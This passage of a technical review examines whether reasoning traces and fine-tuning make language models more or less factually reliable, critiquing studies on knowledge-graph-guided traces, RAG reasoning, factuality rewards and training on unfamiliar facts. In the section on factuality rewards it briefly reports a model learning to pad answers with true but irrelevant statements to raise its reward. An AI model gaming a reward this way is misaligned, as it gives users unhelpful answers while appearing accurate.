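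Yu and colleagues applied their criterion to 58 sources, 34 from their main collection and 24 from a further search. None met it, even without the requirements for margins and for a report of statistical uncertainty, so the studies failed because of their design. Some compared finished models that differed in many ways, as in the 12 pairs. Others had no separate measure of reasoning ability, or trained for reasoning and factual accuracy at the same time.

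It would be easy to read "none of 58" as 58 failed attempts to find harm. But a study that changes several things at once would fail the criterion whether or not reasoning training does harm. If the chance of finding no qualifying study is about the same in both cases, then finding none should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely the harm is:

$$\frac{P(\text{none of 58} \mid \text{harm})}{P(\text{none of 58} \mid \text{no harm})} \approx 1$$

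A large set of well-matched experiments that found no loss of reliability would push this ratio well below 1. Yu and colleagues did not find such a set in their review, and they say that failing their test leaves the trade-off unresolved. Yin and colleagues' two RL runs are closer to the required design than any of the released pairs, but the errors they counted involved missing tools rather than facts about the world.

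## Fine-tuning on reasoning about facts

Most of the traces in the experiments so far concerned mathematics or tool use, which give a model little practice in recalling facts. Several groups have instead fine-tuned models on reasoning about factual questions. When the models had to answer from memory, only very small ones became substantially more accurate. When they had documents to read, they improved most clearly at deciding when to refuse. Making the traces more accurate improved the answers surprisingly little.

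### Traces guided by a knowledge graph

Zhang and colleagues took their training questions from ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, each answered 3,519 questions, and the 3,434 responses with correct answers became the ordinary traces. For the second set, Zhang and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, for the shortest chain of links between something named in the question and the correct answer. For a question about Picasso's art movement, the chain might be one link, "Pablo Picasso, movement, Cubism". They put the chains in the prompt and kept 3,886 traces that ended with the correct answer.

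Every chain led to the correct answer, so the prompt revealed that answer. A judge model accepted 65% of the guided responses and 49% of the unguided ones, which shows that the two models were able to use a strong hint. Because the judge evaluated only the final answers, these results don't show whether the statements in the traces became more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen2.5-Instruct models and two models from SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They tested the models on 23,900 questions from six datasets, including SimpleQA and the test set of ComplexWebQuestions. The table gives the average accuracy over the six datasets, with one attempt per question.

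| Starting model | Direct answer (%) | Prompted to reason (%) | Ordinary traces (%) | Guided traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.8 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 22.9 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9 | 36.3 | 36.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 40.2 |
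| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.8 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.0 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 10.8% to 16.9% with guided traces, but prompting it to think step by step raised its score to 14.8% without further training. At 32 billion parameters, neither kind of trace added more than 0.2 points, and the prompt added more than either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models need less guidance because they already know more.

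The ordinary traces gave a higher average than the guided ones in six of the eight models, even though the guided traces were supposed to be more factual. On SimpleQA, guided traces lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 7.0% to 5.3% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 8.7% to 7.8%. These single-attempt results do not support the conclusion that grounding traces in a knowledge graph is critical for reliability.

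The 32-billion-parameter model also improved most on the dataset it had trained on. Its accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 42.8% to 47.1% with ordinary traces and 47.7% with guided ones. On WebQSP, another set of questions about linked facts, its accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.3% with ordinary traces and 57.6% with guided ones. Training on the questions and answers alone might have produced the same pattern, but Zhang and colleagues had no answer-only version for comparison. Some of the drop on WebQSP may also be due to refusals, since they counted only correct answers.

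### Sixteen attempts at each question

The gains that Zhang and colleagues emphasise come from a different measure, in which the 32-billion-parameter model had 16 attempts at each question. The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If a model writes $n$ responses to a question and $c$ of them are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

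averaged over the questions. When $k$ and $n$ are both 16, a question counts as solved if any of the 16 responses is correct. On this measure, training on guided traces raised the model's score by about 6 points on SimpleQA and 16 on ComplexWebQuestions.

Pass@16 is an upper bound on the accuracy a user could get from 16 responses, because someone would still have to pick the correct one. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, independently of the others, its pass@16 is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. On average, though, more than 14 of the 16 answers are false, and a user who asks once gets a false answer 90% of the time.

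Zhang and colleagues justify using pass@16 by arguing that no selection method can find a correct answer that the model never writes, so it is useful to know how often one appears. That is reasonable for a system that can check answers, but pass@16 can also rise because a model guesses more widely. The sampling settings may also have affected the comparison. At each step, the starting model could choose only among the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. The limit was 95% for the fine-tuned models, which allows more variety, although their slightly lower temperature reduces it.

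With 16 attempts, guided traces helped most on SimpleQA questions that needed three or more links in the knowledge graph. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed that any question without a known chain belonged in this hardest group, so the group also includes questions that Wikidata did not cover.

### Reasoning about retrieved documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model must then work out which documents answer the question and whether they are up to date. *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues for training models on this reasoning rather than on final answers, partly because training on answers alone may teach a model to state facts it has not learned.

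Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 10,342 examples. In about three-quarters of these, the target is a strategy, followed by reasoning that carries it out and then the answer. For a question about the current distance to the Moon, the strategy is to find the relevant documents, decide which is most recent and extract the figure. A model wrote each trace, and the reasoning and answer were scored using further prompts. If either fell short, the model tried again, up to ten times. The remaining examples add a distractor, a copy of the correct passage with names, places or dates changed.

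Kachuee and colleagues compared this method with four others, using the same source material and the same number of examples. The factuality score in the table is the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of hallucinated ones. The average covers 12 datasets, including HotpotQA and CRAG.

| Training target | Average score | HotpotQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.4 | 93.0 | 34.2 |
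| Final answers only | 73.1 | 63.0 | 27.8 |
| Reasoning from fixed instructions (STaR) | 72.9 | 58.0 | 37.2 |
| Quotations, then the answer (LLMQuoter) | 80.1 | 92.0 | 34.4 |
| Reasoning with irrelevant documents added (RAFT) | 80.9 | 90.0 | 34.3 |
| PRISMRAG | 83.8 | 89.0 | 39.2 |

The comparison suggests that some kinds of reasoning data work better than answers alone, which is a narrower claim than Kachuee and colleagues' conclusion that training directly on answers has drawbacks. STaR, like PRISMRAG, trains on written reasoning, but its average is no better than when training on answers alone. Both of these weaker methods lost about 5 points overall, and around half of each loss came from HotpotQA, which had only 100 questions. Part of PRISMRAG's lead may also come from the distractors.

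Kachuee and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component at a time, which should separate the two effects, but the published figures for CRAG are inconsistent. Without the strategy and reasoning, the printed score is 36.1, about 3 points below the full method. Subtracting that version's printed hallucination rate (23.2%) from its printed accuracy (62.4%) gives 39.2, the same as the full method's score. For the version without distractors, the printed score is 37.0, whereas its rates give 36.1. Depending on which figures are right, removing the strategy and reasoning either lowered the score by about 3 points or left it unchanged. The evaluation used 643 CRAG questions, so a 3-point difference could also be due to chance.

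Kachuee and colleagues then removed the documents and tested recall. On SimpleQA, PRISMRAG reduced hallucinated answers from 35.9% to 22.0%, but accuracy fell from 20.0% to 14.0% and missing answers rose from 44.1% to 64.0%. Of the questions the model answered, the share it got right rose only from 36% to 39%. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and hallucination by 10. Fine-tuning mostly made the model answer less often, even though all its training examples had come with documents.

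### Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse when documents disagree, are out of date or do not contain the answer. The reasoning traces follow a fixed form in which the model labels each document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, then classifies the disagreement among them, for example as outdated information or conflicting opinions. After the trace, the model writes either an answer with citations or a set refusal phrase.

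They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others, of which 128 required a refusal. They used three prompts, from 40 to 1,965 words long. They measured refusals with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of refusals that were necessary and the share of necessary refusals that the model made. Before training, no model scored above 0.429 with any prompt. After training on traces, none scored below 0.826.

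Correct answers improved less consistently. On the 487 questions that had a correct answer, Mishra and colleagues measured how often a model adopted that answer as its own conclusion. This rate rose in only seven of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. It rose for all four models with the longest prompt but clearly fell for three of them with the shortest.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also trained two of the models on answers alone, using the same 862 examples and optimiser settings. The table compares the versions with the 40-word prompt. The refusal counts are calculated from the published rates.

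| Model and measure | Starting model | Answers only | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: necessary refusals made (of 128) | 1 | 119 | 127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: answerable questions refused (of 608) | 2 | 52 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: correct answer adopted (%) | 71.0 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: necessary refusals made (of 128) | 2 | 107 | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: answerable questions refused (of 608) | 1 | 53 | 18 |
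| Qwen2.5-7B: correct answer adopted (%) | 75.7 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

Training on answers alone produced most of the improvement in necessary refusals. The traces mainly helped by reducing refusals of answerable questions to about a third as many. This also affects the third measure, correct answers, because a refusal counts as a failure to answer correctly. For Llama, 35 fewer mistaken refusals could explain the whole lead in correct answers, which is less than 2 points. Qwen's lead of 7.3 points is larger than fewer refusals alone would predict, but both fine-tuned versions of Qwen gave fewer correct answers than the starting model.

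Training on traces also raised factual grounding, the share of claims supported by a suitable document that the response cites. Llama scored 71.8% after training on answers and 85.7% after training on traces. The starting model scored 7.4%, but the short prompt does not describe the citation format, so this low score may largely reflect missing citations rather than false claims.

This comes closer to a matched comparison than most studies of factual reasoning, but the two versions differed in more than the trace. The trace-trained models were trained on 27 or 48 more examples, and on labelling documents and disagreements as separate tasks. A committee of other models produced those labels, which gave the models information that the answers lacked. Mishra and colleagues propose a control that would use the same labels without arranging them as a trace. No one has run it yet, so the labels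 could be responsible for the benefit.

The refusal examples in training and testing also came from the same earlier resource, so the models might have learned to recognise their style. However, the questions from other sources that trace-trained models wrongly refused had much weaker evidence. On average, 12–20% of their documents supported an answer, compared with 41–43% for the questions the models answered. The models therefore seem to have learned something about evidence as well as style.

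### Correct answers paired with incorrect traces

If a model learns from the content of traces, false traces should make its answers worse. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* with questions about supplied text. Their traces have two short steps, which identify the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. For the incorrect traces, they substituted the wrong type and the wrong fact but kept the correct answer. They also fine-tuned each model on answers alone.

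CoTemp QA contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains Bing search queries with supporting passages, and bAbI contains simple reasoning exercises. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| Dataset and model | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Incorrect traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
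| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse results in the other three. It gave worse results than training on answers alone in five of the seven. The only exception with a large gap is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO. That model scored 3.4% after training on answers alone, which is so low that a problem with the form of the answers seems likely.

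Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning. This could explain why correct traces sometimes did harm. A model trained on them may learn to take its answer from the fact it has just written, so choosing the wrong fact leads to a wrong answer. A model trained on incorrect traces has to find the answer in the passage, whatever fact it has written. One question was where a man had worked during his time at Haigazian University. The Llama model trained on incorrect traces cited a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell, then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia.

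The content of the traces may still matter. On bAbI, training on incorrect traces lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points compared with training on correct ones. It is also unclear how incorrect the traces were. After training on wrong facts from CoTemp QA, the small Llama model still named the right fact 73.6% of the time, compared with 79.4% after training on correct facts. On MARCO, it named the right fact more often after training on wrong facts (43.9%) than after training on correct ones (21.4%). A model that had learned to cite wrong facts should score close to zero, as the small Llama model did on bAbI. Either the scoring was lenient or some of the substituted facts were not wrong.

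Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy were statistically independent. They found no significant relationship in the two small models trained on incorrect traces and concluded that trace and answer accuracy were independent. A non-significant result cannot establish independence, since the test could easily miss a weak relationship.

These traces averaged about 35 to 85 tokens, which left the models little room for reasoning. A companion study by the same researchers, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), used long traces from DeepSeek-R1 on CoTemp QA. The R1 traces gave the highest accuracy of any kind of trace in three of four models, while the short correct and incorrect traces gave the lowest. Human readers found the R1 traces the hardest to follow. The length or style of a trace may therefore affect the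 answers more than whether a person can verify it.

The content of a reasoning trace still matters for hallucination, even if it doesn't affect the answer. A user who reads the trace about the Royal Air Force College sees an irrelevant fact presented as the reason for the answer, and accuracy scores for final answers don't measure such errors.

### Rewards for factual answers

SFT on traces does not directly penalize false statements, so two groups followed it with RL that rewards factual accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) worked with long answers, such as biographies, that may contain dozens of claims.

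They began by testing existing reasoning models on six sets of such questions. An automatic checker called VeriScore split each answer into claims and compared them with Google search results. Precision, the share of claims that the results supported, was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. It was 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5-32B, so it may have traded precision for detail. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer than DeepSeek-V3 (27.0 against 30.7), so extra detail cannot explain its lower precision. As with the other released pairs, the models in these comparisons are not matched.

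Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote ten responses with reasoning to each of about 3,000 questions, and SFT used the one with the highest precision. They next ran GRPO on about 4,000 other questions. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and search results support $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero and also discourages very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported gets 0.5 from the first term, while an answer with 20 supported claims out of 24 gets 0.8.

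The table also includes DPO on pairs of more and less accurate responses. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each model's answer over the starting model's.

| Version | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on selected traces | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
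| SFT, then GRPO: precision and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |

SFT raised precision by 10.9 points, but the answers contained a quarter fewer supported claims. GRPO raised precision further and restored the detail. The most precise version was the least preferred, because it had learned to add true statements that did not answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he worked in immigration and then listed facts about immigration law. Including the judge's preference in the reward largely prevented this, so the main model's reward includes it and gives detail a weight, $\lambda$, of zero.

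The main model also made fewer unsupported claims, about 11 per answer compared with 22 before training, so its higher precision did not come just from adding easy facts. But VeriScore provided both the training reward and the final measure, and no people checked the answers, so some of the gain may reflect VeriScore's errors rather than better accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models to run the checker in training and testing. They did not train a version with the same rewards and no reasoning, so selecting and rewarding accurate answers might have produced much of the gain without any traces.

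### Rewards for facts inside the trace

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues checked only the answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also checked the trace, as Li and Ng did with FSPO. They started with two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, one of them an R1-distilled Qwen model that had already been through SFT on traces. GPT-4o-mini split each new trace into separate facts and compared them with a knowledge base. The reward is

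$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{all facts in the trace}}$$

A response gets 1 for correct formatting and −1 for incorrect formatting. It also gets 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If four of the five facts in a well-formatted trace are supported, they add 0.8, and the total reward is 3.8 with a correct answer, 2.8 with a refusal and 0.8 with a wrong answer.

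Ren, Qiao and colleagues report that this reduced the R1-distilled model's wrong answers on SimpleQA by 20.3 percentage points without a general loss of reasoning ability. They tested 300 questions, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version of R1-distilled Qwen-7B | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| SFT | 23 | 250 | 27 |
| TruthRL | 4 | 183 | 113 |
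| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |

KnowRL left the number of correct answers at five. Wrong answers fell by 61 and refusals rose by 61, so the model refused more often but did not get better at recalling facts. That is still a worthwhile change for a model that can answer so few of the questions correctly. SFT increased both correct and wrong answers.

The check on the trace seems to have contributed little to this. TruthRL, which rewards abstention without checking the trace, led to only ten more wrong answers than KnowRL, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trace can also satisfy the check with very few facts, since one supported statement receives the same reward as ten. Results on reasoning tests were mixed. The R1-distilled model's score fell from 40.9% to 36.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but it solved one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2025.

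Like Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, this group did not train a version without reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares answers with and without reasoning during training. The model answers each TriviaQA question several times with thinking and several times without, and a judge scores both sets. GRPO then focuses on questions where the two modes differ in accuracy. The aim is to teach the model when thinking helps and when it does harm, not to add new facts.

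## Unfamiliar and invented facts in training data

Fine-tuning can also make a model less reliable by training it to state facts it did not already know, even true ones. Once it has learned them, it starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Experiments have repeatedly shown this with question-answer pairs alone, so the effect does not depend on reasoning traces. Traces could make it worse, because a trace usually contains many more claims than a short answer and developers often check only the final answer.

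### Sorting facts into known and unknown

To study this effect, researchers first need to find out what a model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used questions generated from Wikidata and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Before fine-tuning, they put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples. From each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the questions into four categories:

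| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer correct in all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer correct in some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some sampled answers correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
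| Unknown | No correct answers | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then fine-tuned the model on bare answers, varying the share of Unknown questions but not the total number of examples. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it knew before fine-tuning. It always gave an answer, so any loss of accuracy meant more false answers.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate validation set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown facts out of the training data made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training, up to 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship to the results:

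$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the training set, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by $0.5 \times 8.3$, or about 4 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that did not appear in the training data.

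Training on only unknown facts did much more damage. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, the most familiar category.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", using training data in which half the questions were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, false answers fell from 57% to 22%, and correct ones from 43% to 36%. Training past that point no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

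### Training on 8,000 unknown facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for the cause. They used 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown question-answer pairs about places and creative works, such as a place's country or a book's language. They kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training to measure forgetting. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

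The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the question format in the first one or two passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. Fine-tuning alone did not cause the decline, since a model trained only on known facts did not show it. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less securely, with losses of 18 to 21 points on MaybeKnown questions across the three models.

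The table shows the final accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model under different kinds of training.

| Training | Unknown facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Attention layers carry information between positions in a text. Training only these layers prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. This would suit a developer who wants to change only how a model responds. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, let the model learn the new facts but prevented only about a third of the forgetting.

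Self-distillation came closest to achieving both aims. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on the known facts for one pass, saved a copy as the teacher, and then continued training on all the facts with an added penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the training text, and $\lambda$ is 1. The student can still learn a new fact, but this term penalizes changes to its other predictions. With this penalty, the fall from the peak was 2 points instead of about 15.

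Self-distillation also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses in which most of the facts are incidental. The starting model scored 82.0% on held-out facts. After training on 15,000 examples, it scored 79.5% with standard SFT and 85.2% with self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a 7.4-point fall with standard SFT, but they measure it from a peak reached during training, and the final score was only 2.6 points below the starting model's. Standard SFT did much less harm on this more typical data than in the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts.

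### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. Training may make the model answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, new facts may use up limited storage, or new facts may interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. To tell these explanations apart, they invented places and trained the model on which country each was in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

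Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million invented places with city-like names, but by no more than 4 points when the names were codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple shortage of storage cannot explain the difference. With 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues also tested names that mixed name parts and code parts. They measured how similar the model's representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

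| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two name parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One name part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a representation $k$, called its key, and each answer, such as Italy, has an output direction $u$. The memory is a matrix that adds up all the stored pairs:

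$$W = \sum_x u_{\text{answer}(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$$

To answer a question about $x$, the model picks the answer $y$ with the highest score, $u_y^{\top} W k_x$. Learning a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$ changes the scores for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\bigl[u_y^{\top}(u_a - \bar{u})\bigr]\,\bigl[k_{\text{new}}^{\top} k_{\text{old}}\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last bracket measures the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece as an answer for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. A code has a less similar key, so the same lesson has less effect on Milan. After enough such changes, Greece can overtake Italy.

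The theory predicts the order of the four rows in the table but not the size of the losses. It also describes only one way a model can become less reliable. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model previously got the same question right. Their test would therefore miss a model that had become more willing to guess about things it never knew, so it cannot rule out the explanation that training encourages a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

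### Removing or marking unfamiliar claims

Ordinary training responses are longer than these question-answer pairs and mix familiar claims with unfamiliar ones. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, developed a method called UNIT that deals with the claims one at a time. For each token of a claim, it considers the alternatives that the starting model finds most likely. Another model judges which alternatives would keep the meaning of the text and which would contradict it. If their total probabilities are $P_{\text{same}}$ and $P_{\text{contra}}$, the uncertainty of the claim is

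$$U = 1 - \prod_{\text{tokens}} \frac{P_{\text{same}}}{P_{\text{same}} + P_{\text{contra}}}$$

Suppose only one token in a claim about a city's population is in doubt. If $P_{\text{same}}$ is 0.3 and $P_{\text{contra}}$ is 0.5, then $U$ is about 0.63. Wu and colleagues labelled the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar.

In one version, UNITcut, a language model rewrote each response without the unfamiliar claims. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on mixtures of two human-written datasets. They asked the models for biographies and for descriptions of other people and things, and an automatic checker measured the share of claims that were true. This share rose in all 32 comparisons. On one full dataset, the share for biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen. Llama's answers became less informative in every comparison,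 while Qwen's results were mixed.

The gain for Qwen may be smaller because the method always removes a quarter of the claims. If a model has learned more facts, more of the removed claims will be ones it had already learned. Another concern is that a model could raise its share of true claims simply by making fewer claims.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide evidence against this second concern. They tested UNITcut independently on Qwen3-4B, alongside other ways of preparing the same 3,468 training responses. The table gives the results for 500 biographies, with the numbers of unsupported claims calculated from the published counts and percentages.

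| Training responses | Supported (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| UNITcut | 45.1 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Starting model's own responses | 34.0 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 6 |
| Own responses, unsupported claims removed | 37.8 | 2,453 | about 4,000 | 14 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

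UNITcut removed almost a third of the unsupported claims and hardly any of the supported ones. Training the model on its own responses to questions that required knowledge did not help, even though a model might be expected to know what it writes. Some of those responses contained false claims, and removing them raised the share of supported claims by about 4 points, but the model then made far fewer claims, both supported and unsupported.

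Becker and colleagues developed Recall Rewrite, which tests each claim in a response by asking the starting model five questions about it and sampling two answers to each. The claim stays if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. The resulting model made the fewest unsupported claims but refused to write about half of the biographies. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made false claims.

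Becker and colleagues also varied the share of familiar claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same. When all the factual claims in the training data were familiar to the model, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When only half were familiar, it refused 13. Training on unfamiliar claims therefore seems to make a model more likely to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge, an effect that Kaplan and colleagues' test could not detect. Making half the claims unfamiliar caused most of the harm, since removing the remaining familiar claims lowered the supported share only from 39.5% to 39.1%.

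Wu and colleagues' other version, UNITref, keeps the unfamiliar claims but adds a note after the response that lists them as uncertain. This had no significant effect on the truthfulness of the responses, and the notes did poorly at separating false claims from true ones. The researchers averaged the share of false claims that the notes listed and the share of true claims that they left out. The fine-tuned models scored between 48.7% and 55.4% on this measure, where random notes would score 50%.

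These methods do not transfer easily to reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues warn that their uncertainty measure can mislead when one step depends on another. If a model wrongly concludes that $a = 3$ and then correctly adds 1 to get $b = 4$, the second step may look certain even though its result is wrong. Becker and colleagues did not test prompts that require a lot of reasoning.

### False statements in a model's own reasoning

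In RL, a model trains on traces it writes itself, but these can still contain unfamiliar material because the model can invent facts as it reasons. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces the whole response, including any invented facts. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models retain these facts.

In one study, researchers trained six open models with GRPO, using 3,609 questions from TriviaQA or from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. Before GRPO on QuALITY, they trained the models on the texts and then on short reasoning examples. They sampled eight responses to each question. After training, they skipped questions that the model had always or never answered correctly. For each remaining question, they randomly picked one response with a correct final answer and used GPT-4.1-mini to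 find a false statement in its trace. For TriviaQA, the false statements were confirmed by web search, and a manual check of 200 found that 98% were false.

Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. They put these questions to copies of the model saved at eight points during training, as well as to the model from before RL. If $a_t$ is 1 when copy $t$ picks the false statement and 0 otherwise, the memorisation score is

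$$m = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{t=p+1}^{T} a_t - a_p$$

where $p$ is the last copy from before the false statement appeared and $T$ is the final copy. The score rises if the model picks the statement more often after training on it than before.

The average score was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements that the models wrote in answer to questions outside the training data. GRPO makes responses with wrong final answers less likely, and false statements from those responses mostly had scores close to zero or negative. The increase therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from a general change in how the models answer multiple-choice questions. A second pass through the training data did not generally undo the increase, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point.

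Retracting a false statement did not help. A trace may contain the guess that Mount Everest is in Arizona, followed by a retraction and the right answer. Atmakuru and Goyal compared retracted and unretracted statements on TriviaQA and found an average difference of only 0.08 points. This makes sense because GRPO gives the tokens of a rejected guess the same advantage as the rest of the response.

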